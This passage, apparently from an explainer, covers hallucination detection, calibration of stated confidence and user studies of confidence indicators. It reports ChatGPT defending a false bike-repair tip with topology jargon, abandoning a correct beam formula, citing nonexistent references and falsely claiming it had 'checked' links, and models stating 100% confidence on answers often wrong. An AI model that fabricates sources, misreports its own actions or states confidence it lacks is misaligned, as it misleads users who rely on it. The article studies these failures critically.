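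Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that this is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That seems right for a conductor about to commit a band to three hours of ringing, and for anyone who would otherwise have to find an expert. It is less obviously right for a company that would pay for the resampling on every casual question. A chatbot could limit the expense by resampling only when the subject looks obscure or the user asks.

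Several groups have tried to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the entropy from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe needs only one pass through the model, with no repeated answers (*SEReDeEP*, 2025). But it would probably also give a low score to a mistake the model makes consistently.

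Researchers led by Michigan State University instead make tiny changes to a model's internal state while it generates an answer, and check whether the answer is stable. This method and the probes both require access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. An outsider could run the closed model's answer through an open model and measure how predictable the text is to that model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty, which can be misleading if the two models' knowledge differs.

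*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), from the University of Miami, describes a method that combines repeated answers with token probabilities. The researchers ask the model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning and record the probability of each. They then use mathematics from quantum physics, on an ordinary computer, to estimate how much each probability would shift under a small disturbance. They move unstable probabilities towards 50% and leave stable ones nearly unchanged. Finally, they compute a slightly different entropy, minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared shares. That sum is Jacomy and Borra's consistency score, applied to groups of answers instead of dates.

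In the paper's example, a model was asked to name an oil producer that is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. The model's probability for "Saudi Arabia" was 58%, close to its 50% share of the answers. But the software adds up the probabilities of all five copies, which gives Saudi Arabia 89% of the total, and the adjustment only lowers this to 86%. An interface that showed 86% would exaggerate the model's confidence. The paper also counts Qatar as a hallucination, which is hard to defend, since Qatar produces oil and hosts a large American air base.

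Inflated numbers can still put answers in the right order. Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 116 experiments with eight Mistral, Falcon and Llama models on four sets of questions, some with the models compressed to save memory. Their method beat the alternatives, including ordinary semantic entropy, more often than not. They report this as a win rate, which doesn't show how large the wins were, and the experiments share so many models and questions that they are far from 116 independent tests.

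The adjustment is a single calculation, but the method still requires generating the ten answers and comparing them. It also needs token probabilities. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Vipulanandan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude may behave differently.

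## Asking a model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage adds a few tokens to a single answer, while repeated questioning takes about ten answers and software to compare them. It also works on any chatbot, including those whose developers keep the token probabilities private. But the model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so only a test on questions with known answers can show how often the answers labelled "85%" are right.

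### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues ran such a test on eleven models and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The six ordinary chat models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

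For most questions, the researchers asked the models for brief reasoning, an answer, and an honest probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was right. In multiple-choice tests, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the one for the favoured option. Across all questions, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

The gap varied a great deal between sets of questions. This table averages the published figures over the eleven models:

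| Questions | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| Ready-made answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Predicted lifespans | 61% | 53% |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance test | 82% | 94% |

A simple average of the six rows gives 80% and 73%, so the headline figures must come from a different weighting of the questions. The gap is similar either way.

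The models were most overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on the two easiest sets. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can occur without vanity or any other motive. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer will be underconfident on a test where it gets 95% right and overconfident on one where it gets 50% right. Real models lower their confidence on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy falls.

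The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the sets differ in more than difficulty. The researchers chose how many of the ready-made answers were true, so the 52% for that set doesn't reflect difficulty. The prompt also told each model that it had written the answer earlier. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, so it endorsed nearly all the false ones.

### Guessing when someone will die

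Michael and colleagues wrote the lifespan questions themselves to separate difficulty from other factors. A typical question is how long an American man who has reached 25 will live, and how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. They varied the sex, age and permitted error, and calculated the true probability from official US life tables.

The models' guesses were right 53% of the time, close to the 57% that the best possible guesses would have achieved, but their stated confidence was worse. When a guess had to be within one year, the models gave it a 34% chance of being right on average, but the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave it 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Because the task was otherwise the same, this is much better evidence that difficulty itself produces the effect.

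The hard-easy effect suggests that a model will state too much confidence on niche questions, which are hard for it because the training data contain little about them. This is an inference, since none of the six sets covers a niche subject. The problem could also be worse on niche subjects, because the wording of a question may not show how hard it is. A lifespan question that allows an error of one year is clearly harder than one that allows 20, but nothing in "When was the society founded?" shows that only two web pages mention the society.

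The study also can't show how well models abstain. The researchers dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they hadn't planned a way to score them.

### Do reasoning models do better?

On the lifespan questions, the reasoning models gave much more graded estimates than the chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Their calibration error was about 4 percentage points, against 15 for the chat models. The chat models rounded 91% of their figures to a multiple of 5%, as people tend to do, while the reasoning models rounded 61%.

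Some of the models may have recalled the public life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for this. It found clear signs of recall in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. The Sonnets still had low calibration errors, 4 and 6 points, so recall can't be the whole explanation. But they rounded at least 90% of their figures, and the less rounded figures came mainly from the models that seem to have recalled the tables.

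Reasoning helped less reliably elsewhere. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 gave nearly the same average confidence, 81% and 82%, but Sonnet was right 42% of the time and o3 97%. A reader can't interpret "80% sure" without knowing which model wrote it and how well that model does on similar questions.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not apply to the newest ones.

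### Before and after post-training

Early research was more hopeful. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all trained only to predict text. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size.

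This result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply because the models chose that option too rarely. Someone who asks about a ringing method that doesn't exist needs that kind of answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models write their own answers and then judge whether each was true. The models usually gave a probability close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but their judgements were reasonably well calibrated when it contained 20 worked examples. Showing a model several of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they were their own, probably because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

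After a chatbot's initial training, post-training turns it from a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding the replies that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after this stage on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 assigned to each option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards, its calibration was significantly worse, though it was much better at avoiding common misconceptions.

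A later experiment suggests that the part of post-training that harms calibration is training on people's preferences between replies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The original version and one also trained to imitate good replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, with further training on preferences, was significantly miscalibrated. Imitation training penalises a model for wrong probabilities in much the same way as a proper scoring rule does. Preference training doesn't, and it can push nearly all the probability onto whichever answer people like best.

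### When stated confidence did better

If post-training distorts the probabilities, the model's own words might be a better guide. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five chat models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used about 2,800 questions on trivia, science and common misconceptions. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4, where lower is better:

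| Questions | Share of ten answers that agree | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

For the last column, GPT-4 had to write four possible answers and give each a probability, and the researchers kept the one it rated most likely. On science questions, this cut the error by nearly three-quarters. People also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

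Most of the companies didn't publish token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times. They therefore compared stated confidence with a form of repeated questioning, although many people cite the work as a comparison with token probabilities. In the study of semantic entropy, repeated questioning did better than asking the model to judge its answer. The two results need not conflict, because that study measured discrimination and the table above reports calibration.

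The result also had exceptions. On science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was a worse guide than the share of its answers that agreed (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama 2's stated confidence was not consistently better. Even the best figure for common misconceptions is poor, possibly because nothing obvious would lower a model's confidence in a popular error it has learned.

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, but their prompt put token probabilities at a disadvantage by having the models reason before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token C is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right.

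A model's stated confidence can also carry no information. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 250 questions about logical fallacies and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Both models gave 100 every time, although only about two-thirds of their answers were right.

Small models seem to be especially bad at stating how sure they are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which concerns a Google model with 4 billion parameters, describes earlier tests in which stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Simple formulas trained on the models' internal numbers reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions. The models therefore contained some information about reliability that was missing from the percentages they wrote.

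### How far the wording moves the number

Pawitan and Holmes also asked for confidence as betting odds. On 187 questions about causes, GPT-4-turbo gave 78% of its answers a confidence score of 95 or more. When asked for fair betting odds on the same kind of question, it gave even odds, which imply a 50% chance, for 22% of its answers and lower odds for the rest. Low odds are ambiguous, because bookmakers give them to favourites, and the researchers noticed that models differed in how they interpreted "odds". Under either interpretation, an interface that converted the odds into percentages would show very different confidence from one that asked for a score.

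Pawitan and Holmes's third method was to tell the model to think again and see whether it kept its answer. On the fallacy questions, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers and the older GPT-4 changed 83%. Models were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones, but GPT-4-turbo and Mistral, the third model in the study, abandoned so many right answers that their accuracy fell. The wording of the request to reconsider also affected how often a model changed its answer.

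Newer models give steadier confidence scores when the wording changes only slightly. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, phrasing the request in two ways with the same meaning. The correlations between the two sets of scores were between 0.84 and 0.88, with or without web search. These correlations suggest that both phrasings rank answers similarly, but a correlation can't detect a uniform shift. If one phrasing raised every score by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but at least one set of scores would be miscalibrated.

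*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.986 when only the request for an answer was reworded, and 0.913 when the request for confidence was. The lowest score, 0.895, was on PopQA, a question set built to include unpopular subjects. The differences are modest, but models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less steady. Anyone who builds a reliability score from stated confidence should therefore settle on the wording before testing the score, and test again if the wording changes.

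### A good average can hide a niche failure

The hard-easy effect makes an overall figure more likely to hide overconfidence on niche subjects, because underconfidence on common ones can offset it. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, and gets 855 of 900 common questions right and 45 of 100 niche ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its reported confidence, but its accuracy on the niche questions is only 45%.

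| Questions | Stated confidence | Right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common | 90% | 95% | 5 points too low |
| 100 niche | 90% | 45% | 45 points too high |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% | none |

The error on niche questions is nine times as large, but there are nine times as many common questions, so the two errors cancel. If the developer grouped the two kinds of question separately, the calibration error would be nine points.

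*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, so a test made up mostly of English questions would have given a misleadingly good result. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Averaging over all the steps concealed overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

Testing each subject separately is a remedy only for the subjects someone thinks to test. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for subgroups apply only when somebody has specified the groups in advance. A company might test medicine and law but is unlikely to think of change ringing.

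### Fifty marked questions

Even a company that did think of it would need marked questions. Suppose an experienced ringer writes 50 about the history and conventions of ringing, and the model gets 35 right, or 70%. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.127$$

or about 13 percentage points either way. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anything from 57% to 83%. If its average stated confidence was 80%, the ringer couldn't be sure that it was overconfident at all. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 questions.

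That applies only to the average. To check whether answers marked "90%" are right about 90% of the time, and those marked "60%" about 60%, the ringer has to group the 50 answers by confidence. With five groups of ten, the margin for a group with 70% accuracy is 28 points. Michael and colleagues had a similar problem with their logic puzzles, because they kept only the 86 of 230 that every model had answered in a usable format. That leaves a margin of about ten points for a single model, which is much smaller than the 39-point gap for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but large enough to hide a moderate gap.

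The ringer would also have to repeat the test for every new model and keep the questions off the web so they didn't end up in the models' training data.

### Twenty claims in one answer

So far, each answer has been a single fact. But a reply about the history of a ringing society might contain 20 claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

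$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Designers who add a reliability score to an interface have to specify what it covers. They could correctly label this reply "95%", the chance that any particular claim is right, or "36%", the chance that the reply contains no mistakes. On average, one claim in each such reply is wrong. A reader who wants only the founding year needs the figure for that claim, but anyone planning to reprint the whole text needs the figure for the reply.

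Errors in a long answer usually aren't independent, and this can greatly change the chance that the whole reply is correct. Suppose one reply in 20 is wrong throughout, for instance because the model confused two societies, and the others are perfect. Each claim then has a 95% chance of being right, and so does the whole reply. If every reply instead contains exactly one mistake among 20 claims, each claim is still 95% likely to be right, but no reply is free of error. Lin and colleagues make the general point about agents that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't produce calibrated confidence for the whole task.

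Asking the model for a single confidence figure at the end may not solve this either. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict the outcome better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

### Correcting the number afterwards

A developer can leave the model alone and correct its stated confidence with a formula. Platt scaling is a common method. It takes the original confidence $c$ and calculates a new one,

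$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right) + b$$

where the developer chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit a set of marked answers. The fraction $c/(1-c)$ is the odds that the answer is right, which are 9 to 1 at 90%.

Temperature scaling is a simpler version with $b = 0$ and $w = 1/T$. Chatbot software makes the same adjustment when it picks tokens, but here it changes only the reported confidence. At a temperature of 2.5, 90% becomes 71% and 99% becomes 86%. Kadavath and colleagues found that this one setting largely corrected the calibration of a post-trained model on three tests.

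But temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and can't move a higher figure below it, so it can't correct the example above, where answers given 90% confidence on niche subjects were right only 45% of the time. Platt scaling with $w = 1$ and $b = -2.4$ can, because it divides the odds by 11, turning 90% into 45% and 99% into 90%. The same formula would also lower 90% to 45% on common questions, where it should have become 95%. A formula fitted to all 1,000 answers together would change nothing, because the average was already right.

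These corrections work well on questions like those used to fit them. Tian and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce GPT-4's calibration error on science questions from 0.201 to 0.084. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared four corrections on five open models and found Platt scaling the most consistent. Their software then rewrites the answer with a phrase of doubt that matches the corrected number.

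This kind of correction doesn't improve the answers and hardly affects discrimination. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that higher temperatures improved the calibration of a 31-billion-parameter Google model but barely changed its AUROC.

### Does a correction carry over?

A bell ringer would benefit most from a correction that developers could fit to plentiful general questions and that also worked on bell ringing. Kadavath and colleagues tested something close to this by training a model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They used trivia questions, with 30 sampled answers to each, and the model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia.

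On other tasks, the model sometimes still ranked questions well, but it was usually poorly calibrated. For arithmetic, the AUROC was an excellent 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.04 after training that included arithmetic. On a story-completion task, the model was far too pessimistic, and its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time. On school maths problems, it was mostly underconfident after training on trivia but overconfident after training on trivia and three other tasks, so a developer couldn't have predicted even the direction of the error.

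More recent work is also mostly discouraging. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that predictors trained on a model's internal numbers worked reasonably well on new questions in the same field, but not consistently in other fields. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted to one set of maths questions carried over unevenly to other sets of maths questions and to other models.

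*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that a correction fitted to general instructions did nearly as well as one fitted to the task itself, and suggests that the relation between confidence and accuracy may be fairly stable across subjects. But the paper used the correction to choose tokens while a model was writing, not to tell a reader whether a finished answer was true, so this is only weak support for using a general correction on bell ringing.

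A more elaborate approach corrects confidence scores for many groups of questions at once. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) groups answers by topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, because a model can be overconfident in some answers on a topic and underconfident in others. The method still needs marked answers that represent the subject, and the paper lists the difficulty of finding them as a limitation.

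A developer might get further by grouping questions by how obscure they are. The developer could use Wikipedia page views to form the groups and collect marked answers to 50 questions from each of 20 hobbies. Those 1,000 answers would be enough to fit a correction for obscure subjects in general. The developer could then leave out bell ringing, fit the correction to the other 19 hobbies, and check it on the ringer's 50 questions. That would test whether a correction learned from other niche subjects helps with a new one, though the 13-point margin would still apply.

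## How readers judge answers, with and without a confidence indicator

A developer can test and correct a reliability score, but the score only helps if readers understand and act on it. Without a score, readers have to judge an answer by how it reads and by what they already know about the subject.

In April 2026, slhck.info's *That Time ChatGPT Thought You Can Change a Bike Tube* described how the owner of a heavy cargo bike had asked ChatGPT for help with a flat tyre on a back wheel with an unfamiliar hub. Most of the advice was reasonable, but it ended with a tip to leave the wheel in place, take the tyre off on one side, and patch or replace the inner tube. The owner knew enough to object. The tube can be patched with the wheel in place but not replaced, because it is a closed ring that has to go around the axle, and the frame holds both ends of the axle. Fitting a new tube would require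 cutting it, breaking the wheel, or taking the axle out of the frame, which means removing the wheel.

When the owner pointed this out, ChatGPT defended the tip by writing that a tube becomes circular only after inflation. It then conceded that the tube is "homeomorphic to a circle", which roughly means that it is a closed loop, but claimed that the tube goes into an "annular region" with an open side, so the axle isn't in the way. These are real terms from topology, the relevant branch of mathematics, but the conclusion is false. The owner took the bike to a shop, but someone who had never changed a tube might have mistaken the vocabulary for expertise and discovered the error only after starting to remove the tyre.

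### A right formula with a wrong derivation

In July 2025, the blog post *ChatGPT and beam bending redux* described a similar exchange about engineering. The blogger asked how far the free end of a beam moves if the other end is fixed and a load $P$ acts at the middle. ChatGPT gave the correct formula:

$$\delta = \frac{5PL^3}{48EI}$$

$L$ is the beam's length, $E$ is the stiffness of its material, and $I$ describes the shape of its cross-section. The half next to the fixed end bends, which lowers the middle of the beam by $PL^3/24EI$ and tilts it by $PL^2/8EI$. The outer half stays straight and continues at that tilt for $L/2$, which lowers the free end by another $PL^3/16EI$. Adding the two drops gives the formula.

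The blogger accepted ChatGPT's offer to show its derivation. The derivation had the wrong bending forces in both halves, including the outer half, which doesn't bend, and it skipped part of the working as "standard algebra". When the blogger asked for the missing steps, the result no longer matched the original formula, and ChatGPT changed the 5 in the formula to 11. Someone who had asked for the derivation as a check would have replaced a correct answer with one more than twice as large.

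ChatGPT next attributed the original formula to five reference books. The blogger owned all five, and none contains it, although three have a general formula from which it can be derived. Asked for details, ChatGPT cited a table that has nothing to do with beams and a chapter that doesn't cover how far they bend. It apologised repeatedly but kept producing false references. On its last attempt, it derived the formula correctly except for a sign error.

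ChatGPT had failed badly at this kind of problem two years earlier. The blogger thought its answers had become more plausible since then, partly because it now formatted equations like a textbook. The first answer really was better than before, but the formatting also made the wrong derivation look authoritative.

Apologies can also mislead. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) analyses conversations in which users noticed a chatbot's mistake and pursued it. One user had received several wrong links to software for a laptop. ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal argues that such explanations mirror what the user seems to expect, because the model has no memory of why it generated the earlier reply. Erdal searched for conversations that had gone wrong, so the 24 in the study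 can't show how common this is. But ChatGPT stood by a false claim about the tube and abandoned a true one about the beam, so whether it stands by a claim is not a good guide to who is right.

### Guessing a model's confidence from its words

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested people who, unlike the cyclist and the blogger, mostly didn't know the subjects. Its 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

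The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to participants. They chose questions from across the range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
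| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small) | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o (small) | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROCs were about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. They were also clearly overconfident on the exam questions. When Nature Machine Intelligence published the study, Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that there is "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

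Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not noticeably better at judging answers on it. This suggests that hobbyists should be careful about relying on their sense of being well informed. Real expertise may still help, since nobody tested what the participants knew.

### Longer answers and admissions of doubt

For 179 of the participants, the researchers changed the explanations. They instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the explanations across three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and contained only the answer and the phrase stating how sure the model was.

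As intended, readers' confidence rose with each phrase from "not sure" to "sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions). A model can write a long explanation of a bell-ringing method as easily as a short one, so length is a poor reason to believe an explanation.

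Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those of "not sure" explanations for answers with low internal confidence. In these ratings, readers were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though still worse than the internal confidence (last column of the table).

This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on these same ratings, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But averaged over all the boundaries they tried, readers' ratings of GPT-3.5's answers had an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations.

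Wording that matched the model's confidence didn't help people find the right answer. On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers, and they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A learner who sees "not sure" next to an answer about bell ringing would likewise still need to ask a ringer or check a book.

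Instructing a model to express doubt can also make its answer worse. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When the researchers asked it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ and chose a wrong option instead. Chatbot software could avoid this by adding the phrase of doubt to the model's finished answer.

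### What people think "confidence" means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence indicators and source links, which they group together as factuality indicators. Several of them worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. They began in March 2025 by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a conversation about a medicine's side effects, with high or low confidence shown as a label, a percentage, a symbol with a drop-down explanation, or a change in wording.

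All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confidence" in different ways:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

Several interviewees moved between these meanings within an hour. The last one is the most dangerous, because someone who believes it has no reason to check anything. One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

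Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage is vague unless the chatbot explains where it came from. They could accept a right answer with low confidence but considered a wrong answer with high confidence much worse. One expected to stop using AI after seeing a wrong answer of this kind.

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. About 81% had noticed a wrong answer in the previous 30 days. Nearly everyone checked answers some of the time, while 14 people always did and 39 never did. Those who checked mostly searched online, looked at the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

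Respondents cared most about knowing when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%), law (77%) and money (72%), and cared less about everyday matters such as recipes and trips (59%). Most hobby questions would probably fall in the everyday group, even though the chatbot may be more likely to get them wrong.

About 45% of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. Participants in the Steyvers study did little better than chance at this, so some of that confidence is probably misplaced. But people may do better in ordinary use, because they often ask chatbots about things they know. The Steyvers participants couldn't choose their questions or look anything up.

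### One screenshot for each of 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person had to look at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. In half of the conditions, the answer was wrong. The chatbot said to water the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose that was five times too high.

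The answer appeared either on its own or with one of five indicators:

| Indicator | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Label | "High" or "low" confidence under the answer |
| Bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source icons | Icons under the answer, with no confidence level |
| Source icons and wording | Icons, with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check |

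The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Those who saw a confidence level gave an average rating of 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. The indicator therefore changed ratings as much as correctness did, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. On these averages, a wrong answer with high confidence would look about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence.

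The kind of indicator mattered less. Before people learned whether the answer was right, labels produced the most trust, followed by source icons. Both produced significantly more trust than percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, but the differences were less than a sixth of a standard deviation. No indicator produced significantly more or less trust than a plain answer. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement when half of the answers are wrong.

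People trusted the medical answers least, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues think confidence indicators worked less well on medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between subject areas.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right and asked again. The kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, which is unsurprising because an estimate of whether an answer is right has little value once the reader knows. Whether the answer was right had a very large effect. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. But nobody tells a learner whether an answer about a niche subject was right, so the small effects from before the reveal are more relevant to that learner, and they may last.

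The experiment is limited because people judged one static picture, couldn't click on a source, and had no decision to make. Someone who uses a chatbot for months might learn how often it is right when it shows 85% confidence, at least on subjects where its mistakes are discovered.

### Numbers, phrases and links

A number is the most precise way to display confidence, but the designer has to explain what it measures. The label "Confidence: 85%" fits all four of the interviewees' interpretations. The designer can narrow these to one by writing "About 85 of every 100 answers like this one are right," but only if the developer has tested similar answers.

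Phrases are easier to read but vaguer. Readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase, so Yeh and colleagues represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose two phrases both suggest 60% on average, but readers of the first say anything from 55% to 65% and readers of the second anything from 30% to 90%. The first communicates a firm 60% better. Their software looks for phrases that match both the average and the spread. However, it takes both figures from the judgements of language models, so someone would still have to test the phrases on people. It also has a model rewrite the answer, which could introduce the kind of mistake that GPT-3.5 made about the carts.

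The interviewees valued links because they let readers judge the evidence for themselves, but admitted that they might not click when in a hurry. Some had been given links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred short excerpts attached to particular claims. Such excerpts would have quickly exposed the problem with ChatGPT's five reference books. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who checked sources became better at recognising when to rely on an answer, though they still relied on answers too much. In a niche subject, a link to one good page may be more useful than any confidence score.

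Marking each claim instead of the whole answer could have singled out the impossible tip about the bike, but the reader has to do more work. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### When a score does more harm than none

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 26 of them wrong. A reader without confidence scores who checks 50 answers at random finds about 13 of the mistakes. Now suppose the chatbot gives calibrated scores. It rates 80 answers as 85% likely to be correct, of which 12 are wrong, and 20 answers as 30% likely to be correct, of which 14 are wrong. A reader who checks only those 20 finds 14 mistakes with less than half as many checks.

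If the software assigned the same labels at random, the 20 answers marked 30% would contain about five mistakes. The reader would find those five and accept the other 21 mistakes, compared with 13 without a score. The harm comes from readers checking less, so it would be greatest among those who think high confidence means the chatbot has already checked the answer.

Real confidence scores fall between these two cases. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. Any indicator that gives high scores to most right answers will therefore also give high scores to some wrong ones.

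Warren and colleagues also worry about what happens when readers discover such a mistake. Trust then fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. They conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, because a confident mistake breaks the expectation that the indicator created. This is plausible, but people who saw high confidence probably trusted the answer more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. Everyone in this comparison saw some level of confidence, so it can't show whether a high score on a wrong answer is worse than no score. In the comparison that included plain answers, the kind of indicator made no significant difference to trust after the mistake was revealed. Mistakes that readers never discover are a stronger reason for caution.

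### What chatbots show in late 2026

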